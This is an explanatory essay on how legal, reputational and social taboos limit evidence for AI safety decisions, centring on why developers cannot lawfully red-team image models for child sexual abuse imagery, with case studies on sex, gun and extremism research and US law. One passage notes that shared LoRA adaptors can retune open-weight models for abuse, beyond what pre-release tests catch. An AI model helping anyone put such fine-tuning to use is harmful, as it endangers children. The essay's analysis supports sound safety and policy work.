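# How Taboo Subjects Distort the Evidence for AI Safety Decisions

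## What makes a subject taboo, and how can that distort evidence?

Some people use generative AI models to make realistic images of child sexual abuse, a form of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Governments and the public expect the companies that build these models to prevent this. The most direct way to find out whether a model can produce such an image is to ask it for one, which is a crime in most countries.

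Legal pressure on developers is growing. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reported that new plaintiffs had joined a lawsuit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI, whose products generate images. The plaintiffs say that people used those products to make sexual images of them as children. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers, and even researchers who publish a model, could face criminal charges over what users generate with it. Yet Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, point out that intentionally generating abuse imagery is illegal in the United States, so developers report either testing harmless substitutes or avoiding such tests. The Tech Coalition's industry guidance, *How Red Teaming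 Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, recommends tests that copy how offenders behave "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". It is hard to see how a tester could fully do both for abuse imagery.

The law has some exceptions. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that England and Wales now have a defence for authorised testers, though it is not yet in operation, and that the United States has no equivalent. In August 2026 a US appeals court held that the constitution protects the private possession at home of AI-made abuse imagery that depicts no real person. Jankowicz (2026) attacked the ruling in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*. The ruling probably gives companies little protection, because their tests do not take place in anyone's home.

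Abuse imagery is the clearest case of a wider problem. People who study extremist propaganda, or whether AI helps someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, face different obstacles, but there too officials and companies make decisions about AI safety with less evidence, or stranger evidence, than they would have on an ordinary subject. The size of the difference is an empirical question.

### How developers build and check a model

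An image model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model can turn a written description into a matching picture. The examples it learns from are called training data. Kale and colleagues note that developers often collect this data from the internet with little cleaning, and investigators have found abuse imagery in datasets used to train popular models.

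A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor what users ask for and block some of it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot see how people use their copies. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of what they want. They often do this with an adaptor, a small file of extra parameters that specialises the model for one kind of content, usually made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). People share adaptors separately from the model, mostly for innocent purposes such as imitating a drawing style, but some adaptors specialise a model for abuse. A developer's tests before release therefore cannot show what the model will do after other people have altered it.

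Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do what it should not. The term comes from security, where a red team is a group with permission to play the attacker, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains. When the forbidden output is itself illegal, developers can instead run a proxy test, which uses a harmless stand-in. Kale and colleagues did this by training image models on pictures of blond people and, separately, on pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. The models could still generate blond people in glasses. This matters for child safety because it suggests that deleting every illegal picture from the training data may not stop a model from generating one, if the model can combine things it learned separately. However, the proxy test cannot show whether blond hair and glasses behave like the concepts that matter.

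Hash matching lets developers find illegal files without looking at them. A hotline computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each illegal image it knows about and gives developers the list. Developers then compare the listed hashes with those of their own files. This works only for images that somebody has already catalogued, so it misses newly generated ones.

### Four deterrents

A subject is taboo if studying it exposes people to prosecution, stigma or loss of reputation, whatever their purpose. Much research is dangerous or distressing without being taboo. For example, studying tumours doesn't damage an oncologist's reputation.

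Sociologists use the related term "forbidden knowledge", which *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) defines as knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. *The production of forbidden knowledge* distinguishes two reasons for forbidding it: the only way to get the knowledge is unacceptable, or the knowledge itself is dangerous. Abuse imagery mostly raises the first problem. Publishing that a certain model can produce such images would be useful and fairly harmless, but finding out involves a crime. With weapons, the experiment may be lawful while the answer is an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information.

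Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 academics in fields from microbiology to sociology and recorded the stage at which a constraint took hold: choosing the question, collecting data, analysing them, publishing, or afterwards. Interviewees most often said they were constrained by the anticipation of sanction. This is a chilling effect, in which people leave lawful and useful work undone because they fear the consequences, even if no one ever suffers them. It also makes the four main deterrents hard to observe, since each can deter people who never experience it.

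**Criminal law** most directly restricts access to data. A researcher may be free to choose abuse imagery as a topic, win a grant and publish, but still be unable to hold or generate the material. In the Tech Policy Press article *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn describes red teamers as working "with one hand tied behind their backs" against adversaries who don't follow the same restrictions. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its state law on possession, but the exemption gives no protection against federal law.

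**Stigma** attaches to researchers as people. It affects them when they choose a topic and again after they publish. The sociologist Erving Goffman described how the stigma of one group spreads to people who associate with it. Hammond and Kingston (2014) apply his idea to their own careers in *Experiencing stigma as sex work researchers in professional and personal lives*. Colleagues and friends questioned whether their subject deserved study. After one interview, a senior police officer sent Kingston a message offering casual sex.

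The consequences can be heavier. In November 2021 Old Dominion University placed the sociologist Allyn Walker on leave after reactions to Walker's research and book on people attracted to children, citing concerns for the safety of Walker and the campus. Walker then agreed to leave the post, saying in a joint statement with the university, "My scholarship aims to prevent child sexual abuse." The following May a centre at Johns Hopkins University that works to prevent such abuse hired Walker, according to the Associated Press' *Professor gets new job after pedophilia research caused stir* (2022). Walker stayed in the field, but nobody knows how many graduate students followed the story and picked another topic. Some stigma may still be useful. *A Review of Academic Use of the Term “Minor Attracted Persons”* argues that stigma against the impulse to abuse children plays an important part in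 deterring abuse.

**An institution's fear for its reputation** often affects ethics approval, where a committee decides whether a study may go ahead. In *Reputational Risk, Academic Freedom and Research Ethics Review*, Hedgecoe (2015) used freedom-of-information requests to reconstruct a case at Kingston University in London. In 2004–05 an undergraduate wanted to interview female students who did sex work. Members of the ethics committee worried mainly about the interviewer's safety, and approved the project in October with conditions. The supervisor was dissatisfied with these and asked for a full review. In December the full committee barred Kingston students from taking part. This ruled out most of the possible interviewees, and the project became a survey of what students thought drove other students to sex work. Even this alarmed the press office, which wrote that the story had reached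 newspapers in India, a large market for the university. Hedgecoe could not tell from the documents why the committee excluded Kingston students, only that doing so protected the university and gave the interviewees no obvious extra protection.

In other cases the motive is documented. In 2017, Bath Spa University blocked a postgraduate's project on people who reverse a gender transition. Its committee wrote that such research "carries a risk to the university", as quoted in the Times Higher Education's *Will the infamous masturbation paper increase ethical oversight?* Funders also have reputations to protect. One interviewee told Kempner and colleagues about a colleague who was studying whether alcoholics can learn to drink moderately. When a state council on drug and alcohol abuse discovered that the state was paying for the work, the funding stopped, and the colleague left the field.

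**Official secrecy** restricts both access to data and publication. States have long restricted research on nuclear and other weapons, and an official who discloses a classified result risks prosecution. Unlike the other deterrents, secrecy often allows the research to be done. A government laboratory may have run the right experiment, but legislators, rival laboratories and AI companies' safety teams cannot read it or check it for errors. Scientists sometimes impose similar limits on themselves. After a journal published a synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, a group of leading journals agreed that an editor may sometimes conclude that the harm of publishing a paper outweighs the benefit.

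### Missing evidence and selected evidence

These deterrents can leave a decision-maker with nothing, or with something lopsided, and the two call for different corrections.

In a family that never talks about money, nobody knows whether another member is deep in debt. This evidence is missing, so they should be less certain, and in particular they should not take a lack of reports as a lack of trouble. Someone who knows a used car only through the seller's description has selected evidence. Every sentence in the description may be true, but the seller chose which ones to include. A sensible buyer allows for that and can often guess which way the description is biased.

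The people who have evidence on taboo subjects usually have a licence, a mission or a commercial interest. The law lets hotlines and police forces handle abuse imagery that others may not. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds such imagery and has it removed, also campaigned for new criminal offences covering AI models built to generate it. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced the scheme for authorised testing, cited new IWF figures and named the IWF as a possible tester. OpenAI (2026) published an evaluation of its own tool for detecting abuse imagery. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, and an organisation that deals with the material every day probably understands it better than its critics do. But few outsiders can lawfully repeat the work, so an error could persist whether it was honest or suited the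 organisation.

Both distortions can occur in one field. Amelung, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Discussion on the Costs of Pedophilic Disorder*, looked for estimates of what this disorder costs society. Some figures exist for people who commit offences, because courts and prisons keep accounts. The United States, for example, spends an estimated $5.4 billion a year on imprisoning people for child sexual abuse and abuse-imagery offences. Economists have produced no estimate for people who have the disorder and do not offend. A health ministry that relied on the available figures would see a problem for prisons and have little basis for judging how much money earlier treatment might save.

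Data on offenders come from a selected group. Amelung and colleagues cite a German treatment project in which 80% of the people who came forward because of a sexual interest in children said they had used abuse imagery. The authorities had previously detected only 16% of those users. So of every hundred patients, about eighty had used the material, but police records would include only about thirteen. Conviction records also include many people without the disorder, since only about half of those convicted of child sexual abuse meet the criteria for it. People who volunteer for treatment are unusual too, and the review of the term "minor attracted persons" warns that studies which recruit through online paedophile networks are likely to be biased.

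### What else could explain a gap

It would be easy to blame every gap on taboo. Some gaps have duller causes.

Some evidence is missing for technical reasons. Nobody knows how often people use a given open-weight model to make abuse imagery, and legal reform alone would not change that, because the developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers. Mai and colleagues describe the remaining signals, such as download counts and uploaders' labels for their files, as often self-reported and easy to falsify.

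Money is another obstacle. Police forces in the United States can lawfully generate abuse imagery to test a model, but Kale and colleagues think they may lack the budget or expertise. This suggests that legal permission alone is not enough to get models tested.

Lack of interest is harder to rule out, because a company that doesn't want to test can always cite the law as its reason. The Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* accepts that the law restricts testing but still doubts that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, is much interested in a safer model. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*, however, asks US states for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal action when they work in good faith to prevent abuse imagery. This is some evidence that OpenAI wants to test, since a company that didn't would have little reason to ask.

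Several causes usually operate at once. Amelung and colleagues attribute the gap in their own field to stigma, legal and ethical complications, and a shortage of specialised clinics and of good evidence on treatment. Comparisons can help to separate such causes. Malware is harmful and technically demanding, but developers may lawfully write examples of it and train models on them, and Kale and colleagues report that leading laboratories do so. Developers cannot lawfully do the same with abuse imagery. This difference supports the legal explanation, though not decisively, because companies also have a commercial reason to work on malware, which threatens their paying customers. A change in the law would provide stronger evidence. If Britain's testing defence takes effect and the authorised organisations still test very little, the law was probably not the main obstacle.

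Finally, a gap in the evidence distorts a decision only if the decision depends on what is missing. A regulator who intends to forbid models that produce abuse imagery, whatever tests show, does not need test results to make that rule. They would still need them to choose between two safeguards or to tell whether a developer had complied.

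## Do researchers really avoid taboo subjects?

Some researchers do avoid taboo subjects. When politicians publicly attacked a group of American scientists over their grants, about a quarter of those who later answered a survey said they had dropped or reshaped a line of research. It is far less certain how much research a whole society loses this way, because nobody records the studies that researchers decide not to start. Social scientists have asked researchers what they avoided, and have looked for a fall in published work after something alarming happened to a field. Most of this evidence concerns sex, drugs, psychology and guns, and they have seldom studied abuse imagery or other weapons in these ways.

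### What scientists say they leave alone

Joanna Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz first reported their 41 interviews, conducted in 2002 and 2003, in a short 2005 paper in *Science*, also called "Forbidden Knowledge". They drew names at random from the faculty of top-ranked US universities in each discipline, found drug and alcohol researchers through federal grant records, and approached 95 people in all. CBS News reported at the time that formal limits, such as the ban on federal money for most embryonic stem-cell research, constrained about half of the participants, and that informal or unspoken rules affected even more. Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch* adds that 42% had faced public censure over their own work.

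Nearly all the interviewees believed in free inquiry. Nine in ten rejected the idea that a journal editor should turn down a paper because its results clash with social norms. Yet most could name whole areas they thought people in their field could not or should not study. They had usually learned these limits from stories about colleagues who got into trouble. Some were famous, such as the row over *The Bell Curve*, a book on intelligence that discussed racial differences. Others circulated only within one department. A drug and alcohol researcher told the team about a colleague who wanted to study the effects of marijuana on sexual behaviour. A congressman introduced a bill that held up the entire budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, until the agency agreed not to pay for the study.

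One such story can deter many people who have never had any trouble themselves. People can also exaggerate it as they repeat it, and the interviewers began by asking for a prominent example of forbidden knowledge, which encourages people to find one. The sample is biased in the other direction, because Kempner and colleagues deliberately chose successful academics who had learned to handle the politics of research, which left out anyone who had given up. The interviews are good evidence of how researchers learn to avoid a subject, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

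### After a public attack

Kempner soon had a better opportunity to measure that. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected his proposal by two votes. That October other Republicans asked the NIH to explain the medical benefit of ten grants, and a committee staffer then mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists, most of whom studied sexual behaviour, drug use or other matters related to HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and nobody lost any money.

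The episode is unusually informative because the scientists had been frightened but not penalized, so any change in their work reflected what they expected to happen next. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) describes interviews with 30 of them and a survey that Kempner sent to all 162 scientists involved, about three years after the controversy. Eighty-two replied to the survey.

The most common reaction was to change the wording of grant applications. Half of the respondents (51%) said they now removed "red flag" terms such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from titles and abstracts. One researcher who studied sex workers now wrote of "women at risk". NIH staff often recommended such edits, and most of the scientists thought them cosmetic.

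Twenty-four per cent made larger changes. Seven per cent reframed their studies, including one researcher who switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying married heterosexual couples. Another 17% dropped studies or decided not to renew them. People said they had avoided topics including childhood sexual abuse. Four respondents changed their careers. Two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one moved abroad, and one left academic research.

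Only half of the scientists answered the survey, and the most upset may have been the most likely to respond. But even if everyone who didn't respond had changed nothing, about 20 of the 162 scientists, or one in eight, reported dropping or reshaping research after the attack, although nobody lost a grant. That seems a large effect for a list that its senders had disowned as a mistake.

Kempner's evidence rests on the scientists' own explanations. They were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier, and scientists often abandon projects for other reasons. She had no comparison group of similar researchers whose names were not on the list, and she says her study cannot prove that the controversy caused the changes. It is also unclear which way the sample is biased. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic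 about the study. Everyone in the sample had already won an NIH grant, so it could not include graduate students who watched the affair and chose another subject.

Some scientists became more determined. Ten per cent said they felt proud to learn they were on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. But Kempner found that the defiant researchers censored themselves too. For example, someone might resolve to finish a study of gay men's health but still remove the word "homosexual" from the next application.

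By removing the keywords, scientists also made the NIH's public database unreliable for checking whether funding for sex research had fallen.

### Keeping quiet about beliefs

A researcher can also study a sensitive subject without saying what they think about it. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*. They first interviewed 41 scholars, most of whom named conclusions about biological causes of group differences. They then used the answers to choose ten statements, including the claim that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors at 133 US universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least some of it.

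The professors rated how reluctant they would be to share their view of each statement in a professional setting, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50 across the ten statements. For nine of them, people who thought the statement was true were more reluctant to speak than people who thought it was false. The exception was the claim that universities discriminate against Black people, where those who thought it was false were more reluctant. An official who judged expert opinion by listening at conferences would therefore get it wrong in a fairly predictable direction, even if every speaker were honest, because the views shared there would be a selected sample.

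Attacks on social media worried the professors most, with an average perceived risk of 64 out of 100, compared with 55 for ostracism and only 18 for dismissal. Professors with tenure, which makes them very hard to fire but doesn't protect their reputations, censored themselves just as much as those without it.

Their colleagues were more tolerant than this fear suggests. On average, respondents rated their support for firing a scholar who published the most taboo kind of conclusion at 6 out of 100, and they felt contempt for people who petition to retract papers on moral grounds. Formal punishment also seems fairly rare. In a national survey of US faculty cited in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, between 4% and 11% had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research. Clark and colleagues suggest that professors may overestimate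 the danger, or that a small hostile minority may be enough to make speaking up unpleasant, in which case the fear is reasonable. They cannot say which explanation is right.

About 90% of the professors did not respond, and the most frightened had good reason to ignore a survey about taboos. Keeping quiet about a belief is also different from avoiding a subject. People who study abuse imagery rarely suffer for their conclusions, but any contact with the material exposes them to suspicion. Kempner's scientists got into trouble for their topics, so they are probably a better guide than the professors.

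### Gun research after 1996

Counts of published papers, unlike surveys, do not depend on what people say about themselves. American research on gun violence seems to offer a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for one field and researchers can compare the number of papers it published before and after.

In 1996, after lobbying by the National Rifle Association, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from spending its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The clause, known as the Dickey Amendment, did not prohibit research. But Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount that had gone to research on firearm injuries, as *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* recounts, and many people treated the clause as a ban on research. *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional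 Action* reports that it left CDC officials and researchers unsure what they could study. In 2011 Congress extended similar wording to the National Institutes of Health.

*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020) tracks US studies of gun violence as a share of all papers in the relevant disciplines. It searches a large index of journals for these studies and uses a statistical model to find the years in which the trend changed.

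| Period | Average yearly change in gun violence papers as a share of all papers |
|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | +17.8% |
| 1996–2002 | +3.0% (too uncertain to distinguish from no change) |
| 2002–2011 | −8.4% |
| 2011–2018 | +20.4% |

Twelve years of rapid growth ended in the year of the amendment. At the rates in the table, the share more than halved between 2002 and 2011. Congressional Digest cites another study in which publications on gun violence fell by 64% between 1998 and 2012. But in earlier work that Chien and colleagues describe, the number of papers stayed roughly level after 1999 and fell only relative to the rest of science, which was growing.

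The timing of the slowdown supports the usual account, in which the amendment held back research, but other evidence fits it less well. The restrictions fell mainly on health research, yet in the social and behavioural sciences the share also fell by almost 10% a year, after growing until 2001. Some of that lag is expected, since papers appear years after the grants that paid for them. Gun homicide was also falling in the later 1990s, which may have drawn attention elsewhere. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* that the Department of Justice never stopped paying for gun research.

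The recovery is even harder to explain. It began around 2011, just as Congress was extending the restriction to the NIH. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, President Obama directed the health agencies to sponsor research on gun violence and clarified that the amendment allowed it. Little federal money followed. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counts three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury in the period after the order. Yet the share of papers was about two-thirds higher in 2018 than in 2002, if one compounds the rates in the table. Public alarm after mass shootings and money from private foundations may have revived the research.

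According to a briefing by its Joint Economic Committee, Congress made clear in 2018 that the CDC could study gun violence. But it provided no money for this until the 2020 budget. The Association for Psychological Science's *Funding for Gun-Violence Research Ends 20-Year Drought* reported that this budget contained $25 million, split equally between the CDC and the NIH. Between 2020 and 2022 the two agencies awarded more than $150 million. An earlier study by Lin's team compared those three years with the previous three and found that clinical trials rose by 90% and publications by 86%, as HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding* reported.

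The money may not explain all of this. If the 20% annual growth that Chien and colleagues found had continued, the share of papers would have risen by about 75% in three years anyway. The comparison is rough, since the two teams counted differently and growth that fast seldom lasts. The trials are probably better evidence that funding mattered, because trials are expensive, whereas 47% of the publications in the data had no funding.

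Critics also question the motives of those who blame the amendment. Lott (2019), an economist best known for arguing that more guns lead to less crime, told Congress that academics were "only too willing to claim that they need more funding". He has a point, since much of what people say about the chill comes from researchers who hoped for grants. But their interest in funding doesn't explain why the growth in papers stopped in 1996.

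Congress took away money and created fear at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Unfunded research tends to stop whether or not anyone is afraid. Strictly speaking, the chilling effect is only the part of the loss that came from officials and scientists avoiding lawful work they could have funded. Obama's order came close to testing for this effect, because it removed legal doubt without adding much money. Federal spending on gun research stayed well below that on other public health problems, according to one of Lin's co-authors in the Yale Daily News' *Study shows impact of federal funding on gun violence research*. The agencies may still have feared Congress, or they may have had little to spend, and the publication figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

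A field also takes time to recover after funding returns. When the 2020 funding arrived, a researcher quoted in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Experts welcome new federal funding for gun research* said that for 25 years they had never advised doctoral students to specialise in guns. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* asks whether larger grants will necessarily produce more researchers, since productive scientists need trainees and trainees need established scientists to teach them. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* blames the long freeze for a "disordered and highly segmented" collection of data that supports only narrow studies.

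The source of funding also affects what a field learns. Lin and colleagues found that 57% of the papers funded by health agencies dealt with suicide, compared with 7% of those funded by the Justice Department's research institute. Someone who relied on the institute's research during the freeze would have learned a lot about crime and very little about suicide. Lin and colleagues also mention recent proposals to eliminate the new funding, so it may not last.

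### Threats and harassment

Gun researchers mostly risked their grants, but Allyn Walker, mentioned earlier, lost a post at Old Dominion University. Walker had interviewed more than 40 adults who are sexually attracted to minors for a book about people who do not act on the attraction. According to the Associated Press' *Professor who wrote about adults attracted to minors resigns*, the book argued that less stigma would prevent abuse by leading more of them to seek help.

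In November 2021 Walker discussed the book in a 29-minute interview. Walker's colleagues Triplett and Danner report in *Begin Now to Defend Against Hate and Trolling Attacks on Scholars* that a website hostile to transgender people published a 54-second excerpt, which began to spread on Twitter on 11 November. More than 15,500 people signed a petition for Walker's removal, and some people made violent threats. Old Dominion University placed Walker on leave on 16 November. The university's president defended research on sensitive topics, but added that academic freedom brings an obligation to speak and write "with care and precision". Walker remained on leave until the contract ended the following May.

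The subject was only one of the causes. Walker said that people had misrepresented the research partly because Walker is transgender. Both Walker's supporters and critics had complaints about free speech. *Old Dominion University*, a case file from the campus free-speech group FIRE, records that FIRE provided Walker with a lawyer and also wrote to the university about reports that staff had erased students' messages calling for Walker's dismissal.

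The National Sexual Assault Conference's speaker biography *Allyn Walker* (July 2023) still lists Walker as a postdoctoral fellow at the Johns Hopkins centre. That position is normally more junior and temporary than Walker's assistant professorship at Old Dominion, so staying in the field seems to have set Walker's career back somewhat.

One case cannot show how common such attacks are, and the main study of them was not designed to. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (Doerfler, Forte and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 17 people, mostly academics, who had been harassed online over their research. Several of them studied extremists, criminals or hostile online communities. The team started with people they already knew and asked for introductions to others. Because everyone was chosen for having been harassed, the interviews can't be used to estimate what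 share of researchers experience harassment, but they are more useful for showing what happens afterwards.

Five of the 17 had faced harassment from people they studied who wanted the research to stop. Three said the FBI had warned them of a threat to their lives. One said an extremist organisation in the Middle East had announced a list of new recruits using the names of researchers of violent extremism, with a vowel changed in each. This was especially nasty because researchers in the field already risk arrest under terrorism laws for the material they hold. People who test AI systems face a milder risk, since companies can close their accounts for breaking the terms of service.

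Harassment changed what some researchers studied. One who had worked on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for organised abuse, stopped taking part in such projects, even though the paper that provoked the attacks was one of their most cited. Parents said that fear for their children had kept them from work they might otherwise have done. Institutions sometimes added to the pressure while trying to be responsible. One professor who studied the far right had two grant applications rejected, and one of the reviewers' main objections, a sensible one, was the lack of a plan to keep graduate students safe.

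Other researchers went ahead because the subject had come to matter more. One computer scientist had avoided studying conspiracy websites for fear of the reaction. In 2016 it became clear that Donald Trump, the newly elected president, was repeating material from them, and the scientist decided the work was too important to put off.

Seniority mattered more in these interviews than in the survey by Clark and colleagues. One computer science professor said they had stuck to dull topics until they were a tenured full professor. Both findings may be true, because tenure might make researchers more willing to spend several years on a risky project without making them much more willing to voice an unpopular opinion at a conference.

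If researchers do avoid taboo subjects, those most likely to do so are also the hardest to find. Doerfler and colleagues noticed that their sample had few junior researchers and looked for more, but ended up with only two people who had been students when the harassment happened. Some professors said they kept students away from such projects to protect them. A professor of queer art described excellent students who quit the doctoral programme after harassment began, because they realised they were not up to the fight.

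## Why can developers not test their models for abuse imagery?

Asking an image model for abuse imagery is usually a crime in the United States, and federal law makes no exception for people who do it to make a model safer. Developers who skip this test are mostly obeying the law, unlike the scientists Joanna Kempner surveyed, who had dropped legal work. But developers also avoid some work that may be lawful because they are unsure what the law prohibits.

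### What federal law forbids

Two federal statutes cover AI-made abuse imagery. The main one, Section 2252A of the criminal code, makes it a crime to knowingly possess, receive or distribute "child pornography", the older term that the statute still uses for CSAM. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, explains which AI-made images fall within the definition. A minor is anyone under 18, and an image can qualify in any of these ways:

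- Its production involved a real child in sexually explicit conduct. Pfefferkorn argues that this probably includes pictures from a model that learned from photographs of real abuse.
- A computer generated it, and an ordinary viewer could not tell it from a photograph of a real child.
- Someone altered a picture so that an identifiable child appears to take part in such conduct.

The other statute, Section 1466A, prohibits making, possessing or distributing obscene images of minors, even if the child does not exist. For an image to be legally obscene, a jury has to find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, that it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and that it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Most abuse imagery would meet this test.

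The statutes overlap because of Supreme Court rulings. In 1982 the Court held that states may ban sexual images of real children whether or not they are obscene, because making and circulating them harms the children. In 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, it struck down a ban on computer-generated images that only appeared to show minors, since nobody had abused a child to make them. Congress responded the following year by banning images "indistinguishable from" real ones, and added the obscenity statute in case the Court rejected the new wording too. Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see how that wording differs from the old. When she wrote, no court had ruled on it, perhaps because computers had only just become able to make such images.

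On her reading, the Constitution still protects an AI-made image if it shows no identifiable child, comes from a model trained without images of real abuse, and is not obscene. This protection is of little use to testers. They often don't know what was in the training data, they cannot be sure that a generated face resembles no real child, and only a jury can settle whether an image is obscene. They would also have to make an image before finding out whether it was protected.

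A good purpose does not help either. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew what the material was, but not that the motive was bad. Pfefferkorn describes knowing possession of photographic abuse imagery as "tantamount to a strict liability offense", which means that little else matters. Her example is a journalist's photograph of a soldier sexually abusing a child in a war zone. The photograph might have serious value, and so not be obscene, but it would still be CSAM. If documenting a war crime does not change that, testing software is unlikely to. Under the obscenity statute, a tester could at least argue that the image had scientific value, though few companies would want to make that argument in court.

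Federal law gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three abuse images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This protects people who come across such images by accident, but it would not cover repeated tests designed to produce them.

An online service provider that discovers apparent CSAM on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national hotline. Kale and colleagues note that AI developers and the platforms that host AI tools have such obligations too. But under Section 2258A, which creates the duty, providers do not have to monitor their users or search for violations.

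The penalties are also lopsided. A company risks prosecution and large fines if it fails to report real abuse imagery, but is almost always immune if it reports something harmless. Pfefferkorn expects platforms to report AI-made images without trying to work out whether they are real, and says that platforms already sometimes report photographs that parents have emailed to a paediatrician. But a company that has found nothing has little legal reason to start searching. Many search anyway, because they want to keep the material off their services or fear bad publicity. Still, if a developer has never reported abuse imagery in its training data, the data may be clean or nobody may have checked.

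### The ruling on private possession

The August 2026 ruling on private possession, from the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, at first seems to loosen these rules. Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, of using the image model Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of young children, and of sending some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him under the obscenity statute with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with transferring them to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026), writing for a three-judge panel, upheld that decision.

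The reasoning depends on where the images were and whether they showed real children. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In 1990 it allowed states to punish private possession of abuse imagery showing real children, to protect the victims and shrink the market for such images. The government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no real child, so the judges treated them like any other obscene material in a person's home.

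The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, that they help sustain the market for real abuse imagery, and that they make it harder to prove that a real picture is real. The Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002. Lee expressed misgivings about applying that ruling to today's technology, but a lower court has to follow it.

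Missing evidence may also have affected the case. In 2002 the Supreme Court had left the government free to return with proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual imagery and the abuse of children. The full opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), records that the government instead repeated its arguments from more than twenty years before. The judges looked through some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. They cited a 2012 review by the US Sentencing Commission, in which most studies suggested that viewing abuse imagery does not by itself cause people to commit sexual offences. They also cited the commission's 2021 study, which found that 43.9% of those convicted of possession had engaged in other aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. Such figures and reviews are based largely on people whom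 the police have caught, and none of the research that the judges quoted was about AI-made images. The government had few better studies to offer, though they might not have changed the result.

The ruling changes very little for testers. The production and distribution charges against Anderegg still stand. Testing a model requires generating images, and a tester who sends a result to a colleague might well be distributing it. The judges considered only images that a man kept in his own home and that depicted no real child. Even an independent researcher working at home in Wisconsin, who might be safe from a federal charge of possessing an obscene image, could still face a federal charge for making it.

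This legal position may not last. In a separate opinion, Lee and another judge asked the Supreme Court to give guidance on AI-made abuse imagery if a suitable case arises. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, also argues that the case shows the Court needs to clarify the law.

### Who may handle the material

Kale and colleagues summarise what different groups in the United States may lawfully do:

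| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access abuse imagery | No | No, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Use lists of hashes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train models on abuse imagery | No | No, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate abuse imagery | No | No | No | Yes |

The exceptions for developers are narrow and concern detection. When a company finds abuse imagery on its own platform, the law may in certain cases allow it to convert the images into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise what an image contains, and train a detector on those. A developer would have to work with the police or a hotline to get direct access. Hotlines can give other organisations limited, secure access for building detection tools, but hotlines are not allowed to generate images, so they cannot test a generative model directly.

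Developers have the models and the engineers, and hotline analysts know the material and how offenders behave, but only the police may run the test. The table has no column for academics, who would presumably count as members of the public unless they found an authorised partner. Kale and colleagues compare abuse imagery with classified information. The government restricts both, but people can obtain clearance only for classified information.

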